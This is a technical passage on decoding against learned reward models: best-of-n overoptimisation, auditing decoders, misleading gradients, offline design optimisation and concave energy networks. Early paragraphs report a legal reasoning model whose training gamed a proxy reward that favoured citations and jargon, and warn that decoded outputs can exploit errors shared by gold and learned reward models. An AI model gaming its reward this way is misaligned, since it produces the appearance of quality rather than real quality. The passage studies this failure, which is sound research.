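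With Llama-3-8B and the UltraRM reward model, Kanai and colleagues' method scored higher than best-of-1,024 on both of their data sets. On Stanford's human preference data, its average reward was −1.39, compared with −2.38 for best-of-1,024, and GPT-4 preferred its responses by 51.3% to 42.0%. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, its average reward was −2.45, compared with −2.62, but GPT-4 preferred each method's responses equally often, 41.0% of the time. GPT-4 is a substitute for human judgement, so its preferences are weak evidence about the true reward.

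The proxy reward and the true reward can also diverge during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on a proxy that favoured surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. This proxy was an unusually poor guide from the start, so the result is weaker evidence about reward models trained on human comparisons.

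If the true reward under best-of-n has a single peak as n increases, one can stop increasing n there. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, but this does not hold in general. Suppose outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the learned reward are good, the top 0.1% are also good, and all others are bad. The chance of returning a good output is 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 45 and 63% at n = 1,000, so there are two turning points. A single peak is guaranteed if the average true reward first rises and then falls as the learned score increases, which may be common in practice. Even then, finding the peak requires outputs with known true rewards, which Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method takes as input.

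### Scoring the decoded outputs directly

If true scores are available, there is a simpler check that doesn't depend on coverage or consistency. Fix the network and the decoder, draw 1,000 inputs independently, decode each one, and score the results with the true target. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of n independent scores differs from the true mean by t or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives

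t = √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043.

If the average loss in the sample is 0.12, the decoder's true mean loss is between 0.077 and 0.163 with 95% confidence. The margin of error does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible outputs, because the sample comes from the decoder itself. Halving the margin takes four times as many sampled outputs.

Because losses can't be negative, this also limits the excess risk, the average excess loss over the Bayes-optimal output, to at most 0.163. The limit is loose when even the best output has a high expected loss. In the photograph example, the best answer gets 0.7 of the two labels wrong on average, a loss of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. An audit of a perfect decoder on such photographs could therefore show only that its excess risk is at most about 0.39. Comparing two decoders on the same 1,000 inputs avoids this problem, with a margin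 of error of about 0.086 on the difference, but it only shows which decoder is better.

The audit result applies only to the decoder that produced the outputs. Changing the step size or the number of gradient steps can change what the decoder finds, so any such change requires a new audit. Reporting the best of 20 settings tried on the same inputs brings back the winner's curse, because the highest average is probably partly luck. A margin of 0.058 holds for all 20 settings at once.

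The inputs must also come from the distribution the decoder will be used on. Yu and colleagues wouldn't have found the collapse on BIG-Bench Hard by auditing outputs on school mathematics. An average can also hide rare failures. If none of the 1,000 outputs is a serious failure, the rate of serious failures could still be as high as 0.3% at the same confidence level.

Finally, the audit depends on accurate scores. Mathematical answers are easy to check, but judging an essay requires human raters or another model. If a gold reward model like the one in Aouad and colleagues' experiments assigns the scores, the audit bounds only the average gold reward, and the decoded outputs may exploit errors that the gold model shares with the learned one.

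## Do accurate scores give accurate gradients?

Accurate scores don't guarantee accurate gradients. Training constrains the learned reward only at the outputs it scores, while gradient decoding moves through the points between them. When outputs are discrete, a reward can be correct at every output and still have gradients that lead the search to a bad one. The problem remains when outputs are continuous, because a small error in the reward's value can come with a large error in its gradient.

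### Same scores, different slopes

If every output in the training data is discrete, the training risk depends only on the values of r̂(x, z) at discrete outputs z. Let h be any smooth function that is zero at all of those outputs. Then r̂ and r̂ + h have the same training risk, however much data we have, under both squared error and the pairwise logistic loss. If r̂ minimises the risk exactly, so does r̂ + h. But h can have any slope at the discrete outputs and between them.

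In the photograph example, the reward −0.9 + 0.2u − 0.4v is exactly right, and its gradient leads to the best output, 10, from every starting point. Now subtract u(1 − u), which is zero whenever u is 0 or 1. With v = 0, the two rewards are:

| u | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −0.90 | −0.86 | −0.82 | −0.78 | −0.74 | −0.70 |
| After subtracting u(1 − u) | −0.90 | −1.02 | −1.06 | −1.02 | −0.90 | −0.70 |

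Between the two labellings, the second reward first falls and then rises, because its slope in u is 2u − 0.8, which is negative below u = 0.4. A gradient ascent step from (0, 0) would lower both numbers, but the projection returns them to zero, so the search stays at 00. It reaches 10 only from starting points with u above 0.4.

No consistency theorem distinguishes these two rewards, because both minimise the training risk exactly and an exact decoder returns 10 with either, which is all that Fisher consistency guarantees. Held-out data can't distinguish them either, since its outputs are also discrete. In the three-term inequality, both reward errors are zero and the whole loss of 0.2 is decoding slack.

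The problem grows quickly with the number of labels. With 20 labels, each contributing 0.2uᵢ − uᵢ(1 − uᵢ) to the reward, the best output has a 1 in every position. A uniform random starting point succeeds only if all 20 coordinates are above 0.4, and the probability of that is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. Even with 1,000 random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 3.6%. Starting from the centre works for this reward but fails with the term u(1 − u)(1 − 2u) from the first section, and we can't tell from the training scores which kind of term a network has.

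*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves a closely related theorem about explaining classifiers. If the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, any classifier can be replaced by one that has the same outputs on the surface, and so the same training, validation and test loss, but has whatever slopes we choose perpendicular to the surface. In the paper's example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. If tax is always 40% of income, adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) changes no applicant's score. But the gradient is now about 400 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes the 0.9 for gender look negligible. Discrete outputs are the extreme case, because they are isolated points and the data don't determine the slope in any direction.

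Ordinary training can produce gradients that point off the region where the data lie. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, studied networks that read DNA as four numbers per position, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The four numbers always add up to 1, so the data lie on a flat region called a simplex. Most gradients lay fairly close to the simplex, but at about 10–20% of positions the gradient pointed more than 45° away from it. Larger random weights at the start of training made this worse.

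Majdandzic and colleagues correct the gradient by subtracting its average over the four letters, which removes the part perpendicular to the simplex. Gradient decoding doesn't need this separate correction if it projects each step back onto the simplex. However, real sequences occupy only the simplex's corners, so the data don't determine the slopes between the corners either, and the correction doesn't change those slopes.

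### A small ripple on a continuous reward

If outputs fill a continuous range and the learned reward is exactly right throughout, its gradients must be right too, but if the reward is only nearly right, its gradients may be wrong.

Let the true reward for a number y between 0 and 1 be −(y − 0.5)², and suppose the network learns

r̂(y) = −(y − 0.5)² + ε sin(y/ε²), with ε = 0.01.

With ε = 0.01, the extra term changes the value by at most 0.01. Its slope is cos(y/ε²)/ε, which can be as large as 100, while the true slope is never more than 1. The learned reward has a new peak about every 0.0006. Gradient ascent from y = 0 with very small steps stops at the first peak, near 0.00016, and loses almost 0.25 in true reward, which is close to the largest possible loss. The learned reward's exact maximiser is still within 0.0004 of the best output. Larger steps don't help much, since with a step size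 of 0.01 the first update would move y from one end of the range to the other.

The value error does not measure error in the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) compares the gradient error with the geometric mean of the value error and the curvature error. The two agreed to within a factor of two in 356 of 360 fits, which covered 120 equations and three kinds of model. The ripple follows the same rule. Its typical value error is 0.007 and its typical curvature error is about 700,000, and the square root of their product is about 71, which is the typical error in the slope.

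If the curvature error stays the same, making the values 100 times more accurate makes the gradients only 10 times more accurate. We can also use this relation to estimate the gradient error from held-out scores alone, if we can bound the true reward's curvature. But the estimate is an average over the test points, and a search may mostly visit other points.

### Offline design optimisation

Engineers face the same difficulty when they want a better design but can't run new experiments and have only a fixed set of past designs with measured scores. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes the usual approach as fitting a model to the scores and then optimising over the model. This is offline design optimisation, and it amounts to decoding for a single fixed input x.

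*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) is a standard set of tasks for offline model-based optimisation. The tasks include finding DNA sequences that bind to a given protein, materials that superconduct at high temperatures, and body shapes that let a simulated robot run fast. Trabucco and colleagues warn that simple gradient ascent tends to find designs that the model wrongly scores highly. Staying close to the training data is safer but rules out many of the best designs. For some tasks, including superconductors, the "true" score used for evaluation comes from another trained model.

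A theorem by Balkanski and Singer, discussed in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), rules out a general solution. It concerns a family of concave rewards with values between 0 and 1. A polynomial number of samples is enough to predict these rewards accurately on average, and anyone who knew the reward could maximise it efficiently. Yet no algorithm that sees only polynomially many samples can guarantee a gap to the maximum much smaller than 1/2. The best design depends on how the coordinates divide into groups, and the samples almost never reveal the part of the grouping that matters.

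A positive result therefore has to assume something about gradients. Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, compare a search that follows the learned gradient with one that follows the true gradient from the same start. Let G be the largest true slope, K the fastest rate at which the true slope changes, and ζ the largest gradient error anywhere. After T steps of size η, the true scores of the two searches differ by at most

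ηTG(1 + ηK)^(T−1) ζ.

Each step adds at most ηζ to the distance between the searches, and differences in the true slope can multiply the existing distance by up to 1 + ηK. For the reward −(y − 0.5)², G = 1 and K = 2, so with η = 1/T the bound is at most about 7.4ζ. The bound is informative for a gradient error of 0.01, which gives 0.074, but not for the ripple's error of 100, which gives about 739.

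The bound doesn't compare the result with the best design. With η = 1/T, even a search that follows the true gradient moves only from 0 to about 0.43.

### Can matching score differences fix the gradients?

Hoang and colleagues' method, MATCH-OPT, takes pairs of designs y and y′ with scores s and s′ and minimises

(s′ − s − (y′ − y) · ∫₀¹ ∇r̂(y + t(y′ − y)) dt)².

The integral of the learned slope along the straight line from y to y′ equals r̂(y′) − r̂(y), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The exact loss therefore measures errors in score differences and constrains only the average slope between two designs. Between 00 and 10, the average slope is 0.2 with or without the trap, so both rewards have zero loss.

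In practice, MATCH-OPT approximates the integral from the slopes at six points along the line. This would usually detect the ripple, whose slopes vary widely from point to point. It wouldn't detect the trap, because the trap's slope changes at a constant rate, which makes the approximation exact.

Hoang and colleagues tested the method on six Design-Bench tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs. The scores below are averaged over four runs and scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores in a larger hidden data set. Plain regression here means gradient ascent on a network fitted only to the scores.

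| Task | Plain regression, best design | MATCH-OPT, best design | Plain regression, median | MATCH-OPT, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot shape | 0.271 | 0.931 | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| D'Kitty robot shape | 0.895 | 0.957 | 0.742 | 0.887 |
| Hopper robot controller | 0.780 | 1.572 | 0.089 | 0.393 |
| Superconductor | 0.699 | 0.732 | 0.641 | 0.439 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.954 | 0.977 | 0.510 | 0.594 |
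| DNA, 10 letters | 0.966 | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.720 |

The gains were large on the robot tasks, but the median design got worse on superconductors and the longer DNA sequences. MATCH-OPT had the best average rank of the ten methods. However, when the methods were ranked by their best designs, CMA-ES came second, and it is an evolutionary search that uses the learned scores but no gradients.

Hoang and colleagues also measured gradient errors directly on a four-dimensional test function. MATCH-OPT did as well as plain regression on test points drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and better on points drawn from narrower distributions. Hoang and colleagues describe the narrower distributions as further from the data, but their points are closer to the centre of the training set, so the experiment doesn't show that MATCH-OPT's gradients are better outside the training data.

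Pairs of points that are close together give more information about the gradient, because the average slope over a short distance is nearly the slope at a point. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to match the score differences between each point and its nearest neighbours. It proves that this aligns the gradients if the data contain close neighbours in every direction. In a simulated network of oscillators, 200 steps with the exact gradient reduced the loss to 0.048. An ordinary learned model reached 0.131 and the locality-aware model reached 0.081, so better gradients closed about 60% of the gap between the ordinary model and the exact gradient. The argument doesn't apply to discrete outputs, because their nearest neighbours differ by a whole label.

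The amount of data matters for the same reason. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) show in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* that the gradient error rises sharply as the training set shrinks. They train the network on artificial smooth functions that resemble the data, then fine-tune it on the real scores. This improved designs when data were scarce, but the method assumes that the true reward is smooth, at least where it is high.

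Qian and colleagues ask for less than accurate gradients everywhere. If the true reward is concave and the gradient error is at most ζ at the points the search visits, the average of those points has a true reward within

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the maximum, where D is the greatest distance between two allowed points. With G = D = 1, ζ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, that is about 0.02. Unlike Hoang and colleagues' bound, this one does compare the result with the best design. But the learned reward decides which points the search visits, so nobody knows in advance where the gradients have to be accurate.

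Qian and colleagues' practical method builds paths of improving designs from the data and trains a generative model on them. The method had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. They acknowledge that it doesn't verify the theorem's condition.

Another option is to let the search depart from the gradient. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) learn a separate step size for each coordinate from sequences of high-scoring designs. The step sizes can be negative, so the search can move against a misleading slope. However, the rule that sets them must still be learned from the same limited data.

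### Training on slopes or fractional outputs

If the target loss has a formula that also works for fractional outputs, we can train the network on the derivatives of that formula. In the photograph example, the formula for the number of wrong labels extends to fractional u and v. The derivative of the negative of this number with respect to u is 2y₁ − 1, where y₁ is the true animal label. Squared error leads the network to predict the mean of this derivative, which is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The same calculation for the dog label gives 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. These are the correct slopes, so this training is consistent for gradients as well as scores.

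It also reveals the ripple, whose mean squared error is 0.00005 in value but 5,000 in slope. However, the training data must include slopes, which annotators don't provide when they compare finished outputs.

To train on fractional outputs, we only need a rule for scoring them, such as the extended IOU that deep value networks use. If the score is defined only on discrete outputs, we can round each label to 1 with probability equal to its fractional value, score the result, and train the network to predict that score at the fractional point. At (0.5, 0), half of the roundings give 00 and half give 10, so the correct prediction is −0.8. The reward with the trap gives −1.05 there, and this error now increases the training loss.

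With this rule, an exact minimiser over the whole square has the right slopes, but an approximate one can still have ripples that make its slopes wrong. The fractional points used in training also have to cover the paths the decoder takes.

### Penalties on sensitivity

Another idea is to prefer a less sensitive network among those that fit the data equally well. Two papers do this for sensitivity to the network's weights, rather than to its input. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to the weights and penalises the probability that the network's average prediction on the data changes by more than a set amount. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) penalises the gradient of the average prediction with respect to the weights. This second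 penalty improved existing design methods by up to 9.6%, but its justification assumes that a small change to the weights would turn the network into the true reward.

Gradient decoding follows the reward's slope with respect to the output, and neither penalty limits that slope. Suppose the photograph reward contains the term −a·u(1 − u), where a is a trainable weight. The term is zero at every discrete output, so changing a does not affect any prediction in the data, and neither penalty would depend on the size of a.

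Directly limiting the output slope does constrain the trap. If the slope in u can't exceed L and has to average 0.2 between 00 and 10, it must be positive on at least a fraction 0.2/L of the line. That is 20% for L = 1, 67% for L = 0.3 and 100% for L = 0.2. The limit is most useful when it is close to the true slope, which we usually don't know. If it is too low, the network can't fit the scores.

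### Testing the gradients

If we can query the true score s at any point, we can measure its slope in a direction e with two queries:

[s(y + he) − s(y − he)] / 2h.

In the ripple example, the learned slope at y = 0.1 is about 57, while a finite difference from two queries of the true score, with h = 0.01, gives the correct value of 0.8. Measuring a full gradient in d dimensions this way takes 2d queries, but two are enough to check whether a small step along the learned gradient would raise the true score.

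If each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the measured slope has an error of about 0.7 when the distance h is 0.01 and 0.07 when h is 0.1. A larger h reduces the error from noise, but the measurement can then miss real changes in slope.

A small enough step along the learned gradient still raises the true score as long as the gradient's error is smaller than the true gradient. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) points out that steps may fail once the two are of similar size. This eventually happens near any smooth interior peak, where the true gradient shrinks to zero. For the reward −(y − 0.5)², a gradient error of 0.01 can stop the search up to 0.005 from the peak, where the reward is only 0.000025 below its maximum.

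We can't certify the gradients between tested points from a finite number of tests unless we also know how fast the gradients change. With the ripple, the learned gradient can change by 1 within a distance of one millionth.

For discrete outputs, we can check the gradient with little computation and no true scores by changing one label and comparing the change in the learned reward with the learned slope. At 00 in the photograph example, changing the animal label raises the learned reward by 0.2, but the slope of the reward with the trap is −0.8. The opposite signs show that the gradient is misleading there, although agreement at the discrete outputs wouldn't rule out a dip in the learned reward between them.

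A search can also be restricted to steps that improve the true score, a method that *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* describes as robust even when the learned model is imperfect. This requires at least one query of the true score per step. It prevents the search from making the output worse, but it can't help a search that stops too early, as happens at 00, where the reward with the trap yields no step to test.

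## When does gradient search find the best-scoring output?

Gradient search provably approaches the highest learned reward if the reward is concave over the relaxed outputs, meaning that it never curves upwards and so has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. Ordinary deep networks aren't concave, so the search can stop at a peak well below the highest. This shortfall is the decoding slack, the last term in the three-term inequality. Rounding the relaxed output can add to the slack even when the search succeeds.

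### Structured prediction energy networks

Belanger and McCallum (2016), in *Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, used gradient decoding for problems with many yes/no labels. With the sign changed from energy to reward, their network has the form

r̂(x, y) = Σᵢ yᵢ bᵢ·F(x) + h(Cy).

F extracts features from the input, and the vector bᵢ turns them into a score for label i. The matrix C and the small network h score combinations of labels, so they can learn, for example, that two labels exclude each other.

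With m labels, the search moves through the cube [0, 1]^m. Belanger and McCallum use mirror descent. In reward terms, each step adds η times a label's slope to that label's log-odds. The slopes in the photograph example are 0.2 and −0.4, so one step with η = 1 moves the centre (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.40). The values stay strictly between 0 and 1, so the method needs no projection.

The network is trained with the structured hinge loss, which can be inconsistent even with exact search. Computing this loss requires finding the output with the highest sum of target loss and reward, and gradient search is used for this too. Suppose the target loss is the number of wrong labels, the true output scores 5, and the search finds an output with one wrong label that scores 3. The hinge loss is then max(0, 1 + 3 − 5) = 0, so the network learns nothing from this example. If the search missed an output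 with two wrong labels that scores 6, the loss should have been 2 + 6 − 5 = 3.

Belanger and McCallum write that prediction "lacks algorithmic guarantees, since it only performs local optimization of the energy". The final values also need not be close to 0 or 1, although they often were. On Bibtex, a text-tagging data set, the search returned an output with a lower reward than the true labelling about 8% of the time. It missed the best-scoring output in those cases and may have missed it in others, since the true labelling need not have the highest reward. The method still reached an F1 score of 42.2, compared with 38.9 for a network that scored each label separately.

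### Comparing gradient search with exact search

The slack usually can't be measured because the highest reward is unknown. Tu and Gimpel (2019), in *Benchmarking Approximate Inference Methods for Neural Structured Prediction*, chose a reward for which exact search is possible. The reward is the sum of a score for each word's label and a score for each pair of neighbouring labels, so the Viterbi algorithm can find the best sequence by dynamic programming.

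They compared exact search with gradient search and with an inference network, which is a second network trained to produce a high-reward output directly from x. The table gives the average slack before rounding, with accuracy in brackets (F1 for named entities). Gradient search took 50 steps on the first two tasks and 1,000 on the third.

| Search method | Parts of speech, 25 labels | Named entities, 17 labels | Grammatical categories, 400 labels |
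|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 (90.9) | 0 (91.6) | 0 (94.3) |
| Gradient | 0.16 (90.8) | 0.18 (89.8) | 6.10 (90.1) |
| Inference network | 1.13 (91.3) | 0.34 (90.8) | 1.77 (94.2) |
| Inference network, then 10 gradient steps | 0.05 (91.2) | 0.07 (91.5) | 0.31 (94.4) |

With 400 labels, gradient search got stuck. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 raised the average reward by only 0.01, even though Tu and Gimpel helped the search by using the correct answers to choose a learning rate for each test sentence. Starting from the inference network's output instead of a random point removed most of the shortfall in reward, so the random start had caused much of it.

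More slack didn't always mean lower accuracy. In part-of-speech tagging, the inference network had the most slack but was 0.4 points more accurate than exact search. Its training also included a standard classification loss on the true labels, so it wasn't trained only to imitate the search.

### Training the decoder

An inference network has low slack on average if training goes well, but nothing bounds its slack on a new input. Tu and Gimpel found that its search errors tended to be larger on sentences with unusual wording, and that this tendency was weaker for gradient search. *An Exploration of Arbitrary-Order Sequence Labeling via Energy-Based Inference Networks* (Tu, Liu and Gimpel, 2020) extended the method to rewards that depend on long stretches of labels. Decoding was as fast as with an ordinary classifier, but exact search is impractical for many of these rewards, so the network's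 slack on them is unknown.

Training the reward and the inference network together brings back the problem with the hinge loss. Tu, Pang and Gimpel (2019) point out in *Improving Joint Training of Inference Networks and Structured Prediction Energy Networks* that the loss may be zero only because the inference network is still too poor to find a violation. They let the inference network keep learning when the hinge loss is zero, which made training more stable.

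Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017), in *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, use unrolled training. They fix the number of gradient steps T, treat all T steps as one computation from x to an output y_T, and train the reward so that y_T is close to the truth. This training can be Fisher consistent even if the search never reaches the highest reward. If the loss is the squared error of y_T and the network is flexible enough, the minimiser makes y_T equal to the label means, and rounding at one half then minimises the expected number of wrong labels.

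The guarantee applies only to the search used in training. For the photograph, the label means are (0.6, 0.3). Suppose training produces the reward

r̂ = −½(u − 1.23)² − ½(v − 0.615)²

for a search that starts at (0, 0) and takes three steps of size 0.2. The search ends at (0.6, 0.3), which rounds to the best output, 10. If we let it continue, v passes 0.5 at the eighth step and the search converges to (1, 0.615). That rounds to 11, which has 0.4 more wrong labels on average. A better search therefore gives a worse answer.

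Belanger and colleagues recommend using the same number of steps in training and in use. They acknowledge that with few steps the procedure may no longer minimise the energy. In their image-denoising experiments, three steps worked better than 20. When the task was to identify who did what to whom in newspaper sentences, unrolled training reached an F1 score of 80.7, compared with 80.0 for a simpler model that scored each role separately. On text from a different source, it scored 69.4, slightly below the simpler model's 69.9.

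### Rewards that are concave in the output

Another response is to restrict the network so that false peaks can't occur. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, build each layer as

z_{i+1} = g(Wᵢzᵢ + Vᵢy + bᵢ),

where the weights Wᵢ are non-negative and g is convex and never decreases, like the common ReLU function max(0, t). Sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, and applying g keeps them convex, so the final output is convex in y. Its negative is a concave reward. The input x can enter through an ordinary network with no such restrictions.

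Concavity also provides a certificate for each individual search. A concave function lies below all its tangent planes, so if the gradient at the current point y is (g₁, …, g_m), then

relaxed slack ≤ Σᵢ max(gᵢ(1 − yᵢ), −gᵢyᵢ).

At the centre of the square, the photograph's gradient (0.2, −0.4) gives a limit of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which equals the true slack because the reward is linear. Amos and colleagues' search method gets a tighter limit by combining the tangent planes from several points.

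ReLU networks can also be optimised exactly. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, explain that minimising an input-convex ReLU network over a box is a linear program, which standard software solves to the global optimum. For a general ReLU network, the exact formulation needs a yes/no variable for every hidden unit and is NP-hard. Passing the network's gradients to a standard solver avoids that formulation but doesn't guarantee a global optimum.

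Requiring the reward to be concave can reduce accuracy, because the best reward may not be concave. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) notes that large enough input-convex networks can approximate any convex function, but this doesn't remove that limit. Belanger and colleagues' convex version scored 80.3 on the newspaper sentences, compared with 80.7 without the restriction. It also failed at denoising images, because edge detection needs filters with both positive and negative weights and the convex version allowed only positive ones. A different convex energy that allowed both denoised images well, so the failure came from the architecture rather than from convexity itself.

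Liu and colleagues suggest training three small networks before committing to an input-convex model: an ordinary one, an input-convex one trained on the target, and an input-convex one trained on the target's negative. If either convex network is nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on held-out data, requiring convexity loses little accuracy. In their case studies on food aid, oil wells and wine blending, input-convex networks matched the accuracy of ordinary ones.

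### A consistent loss for energy networks

Finding the highest reward helps only if the reward is right. Blondel, Llinares-López and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Energy Networks with Generalized Fenchel-Young Losses*, give a training loss that connects the two. They write the reward of a relaxed output p as

r̂(x, p) = Φ(v, p) − Ω(p), with v = g(x),

where g is a network, Φ measures how well p fits the input, and Ω is a fixed regulariser such as ½‖p‖². The generalized Fenchel–Young loss for a true output y is

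max over p of r̂(x, p), minus r̂(x, y).

The loss is the decoding slack of the true output. It is zero if the true output has the highest reward, and computing its gradient doesn't require differentiating through the search.

Decoding has two stages. A search finds the soft output p̂ with the highest reward, and a rounding rule designed for the target loss turns p̂ into a discrete output. Blondel and colleagues prove that

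(excess target risk)² ≤ 8σ²M × (excess surrogate risk),

where σ depends on the target loss. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The target loss has the form ⟨φ(z), Vφ(y) + b⟩ + c(y) for some code φ, matrix V, vector b and function c. The Hamming loss qualifies with φ(y) = y.
- The reward's Φ is ⟨v, φ(p)⟩ with the same code φ, so it is linear in v.
- The training loss is smooth in v, with its slope changing at a rate of at most M. A concave Φ and a strongly convex Ω help to ensure this.
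- The search finds the exact soft output p̂.

The proof resembles the one for a known loss. The derivative of the training loss with respect to v is φ(p̂) − φ(y), so at the minimum φ(p̂) equals the average E[φ(Y) | x]. For the photograph with φ(y) = y, the soft output is (0.6, 0.3).

The regulariser Ω is essential. For example, if a single label is 1 with probability 0.6 and the reward is vp without Ω, the expected loss is max(v, 0) − 0.6v, which is lowest at v = 0. Every p then has the same reward, so the search can return any of them. With Ω(p) = ½p², the expected loss is lowest at v = 0.6, and the search returns p̂ = 0.6. In Blondel and colleagues' experiments, removing the regulariser lowered accuracy on one data set from 80.2% to 68.4%.

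An ordinary deep reward fails the linearity condition because no fixed code φ separates x from the output. It also fails the exact-search condition because it isn't concave. Even an exact search might not help, because if the reward has two equally high peaks, training can balance them so that their average equals the label means, while the search returns only one.

Blondel and colleagues also apply the theorem to a reward that includes products of pairs of labels, but their proof has a gap there. The proof would require the product of the two soft labels, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, to equal the probability that both labels are 1, which is 0.3. The loss isn't smooth for all pairwise weights, and if we allow only weights that make the reward concave, the proof's gradient step can leave that set. The guarantee still holds for the Hamming loss, which needs only the label means, because the reward's linear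 term is enough to get those right.

### Does the theorem cover input-concave networks?

The input-concave network that Blondel and colleagues test has the reward

r̂(x, p) = ⟨g(x), p⟩ − Ψ(p) − Ω(p),

where Ψ is a trained input-convex network. They treat Ψ's weights as part of v. The reward isn't linear in those weights, so the theorem as they state it doesn't apply.

We can get around this for the Hamming loss by fixing Ψ at its trained weights and counting it as part of the regulariser. The reward is then linear in g(x), and Ψ + Ω is still strongly convex. Let γ be the strength of that convexity and μ the vector of label means for x. The expected loss for x then exceeds the lowest value that any g could achieve with this Ψ by at least

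(γ/2)‖p̂ − μ‖².

Minimising over Ψ as well cannot raise the minimum, so the excess over the joint minimum is at least as large as the excess with Ψ fixed. The bound therefore holds whatever weights training produces for Ψ, even if Ψ also depends on x. It does require a linear term with freely adjustable coefficients and training with this particular loss. Search is still tractable for a concave reward trained on preference comparisons, but the bound does not apply.

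The result also suggests that Ψ may not add much. With an unrestricted g, the ideal soft output is μ for every Ψ, and a plain network that predicts each label separately has the same ideal output. Ψ can help only when data or the network's flexibility is limited.

Blondel and colleagues' 2022 experiments fit this picture. The table shows the percentage of labels predicted correctly, averaged over three runs.

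| Data set | Each label separately | Ordinary energy network | Input-concave network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 80.03 | 79.99 | 80.00 |
| Scene | 91.35 | 91.24 | 90.64 |
| Mediamill | 96.91 | 96.68 | 96.95 |
| Birds | 91.74 | 91.41 | 91.77 |
| Emotions | 79.79 | 79.35 | 79.73 |
| Cal500 | 86.25 | 86.25 | 86.35 |

The input-concave network did better than the ordinary energy network on five of the six data sets, though only by 0.01 points on Yeast. The largest difference was 0.60 points, on Scene, where the ordinary network was better. Concavity did little harm to performance here, but neither energy network was clearly better than predicting each label separately. The networks and problems were small, so the results provide little evidence about rewards for long texts.

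### How many steps are enough?

The theorem assumes an exact soft output, but a real search stops after T steps. Suppose the reward is strongly concave with strength γ and its gradient changes at a rate of at most β. Each step of projected gradient ascent with step size 1/β then multiplies the slack by at most 1 − γ/β. If the condition number β/γ is 10, at most 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 of the initial slack remains after 50 steps.

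The distance to p̂ shrinks more slowly, by the square root of this factor, and the distance is what matters for rounding. If rounding at one half gets a label wrong, the expected number of mistakes on that label rises by |2μᵢ − 1|, which is at most twice the gap between μᵢ and the soft value. Adding up the m labels and starting from the centre of the cube gives

extra mistakes ≤ √(8mS/γ) + m(1 − γ/β)^(T/2),

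where S is the excess surrogate risk. With a condition number of 10, the search adds at most 0.07 mistakes per label after 50 steps and 0.005 after 100. For 20 labels, γ = 2, S = 0.01 and 100 steps, the whole bound is 0.89 + 0.10, or about one extra mistake in 20 labels. Almost all of it comes from training. S isn't directly observable, because even an ideal predictor has a positive loss when the labels are uncertain.

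For the photograph, the search is certain to round correctly once it is within 0.1 of (0.6, 0.3). With the same condition number, getting that close from the centre takes at most 16 steps.

ReLU networks don't satisfy the smoothness condition, because their slopes change abruptly. Amos and colleagues note that plain gradient descent then needs carefully chosen, often shrinking, steps. Smooth activations avoid this problem. Strong concavity is easy to add, and *Optimizing Functionals on the Space of Probabilities with Input Convex Neural Networks* (2021) suggests using a small quadratic term. However, adding this term only at decoding time can change the answer. Subtracting ½(u² + v²) from the correct photograph reward, 0.2u − 0.4v − 0.9, moves the peak from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0), which rounds to 00 instead of 10.

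### When rounding preserves the guarantee

The rounding rule has to match the target loss. One half is the right threshold for the Hamming loss, but if missing a label adds three times as much loss as a false alarm, the right threshold is one quarter. Answering "no dog" then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and answering "dog" has an expected loss of 0.7, so the best output is 11. Belanger and McCallum, who wanted a high F1 score, tuned their threshold on held-out data.

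For some losses, no threshold always gives the best output. Under the 0-1 loss, the best output for the photograph is 00, with probability 0.4. If the two labels were independent with the same means, the best output would be 10, with probability 0.42. The soft output is (0.6, 0.3) in both cases, so no rounding rule can return the best output in both. A consistent method would need a code φ that also includes combinations of labels.

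Correct scores on every complete output don't solve this either. Let the reward of each labelling be its probability, which is right for this loss, and add u(1 − u) + v(1 − v) to it between the labellings:

r̂ = 0.4 − 0.1u − 0.4v + 0.4uv + u(1 − u) + v(1 − v).

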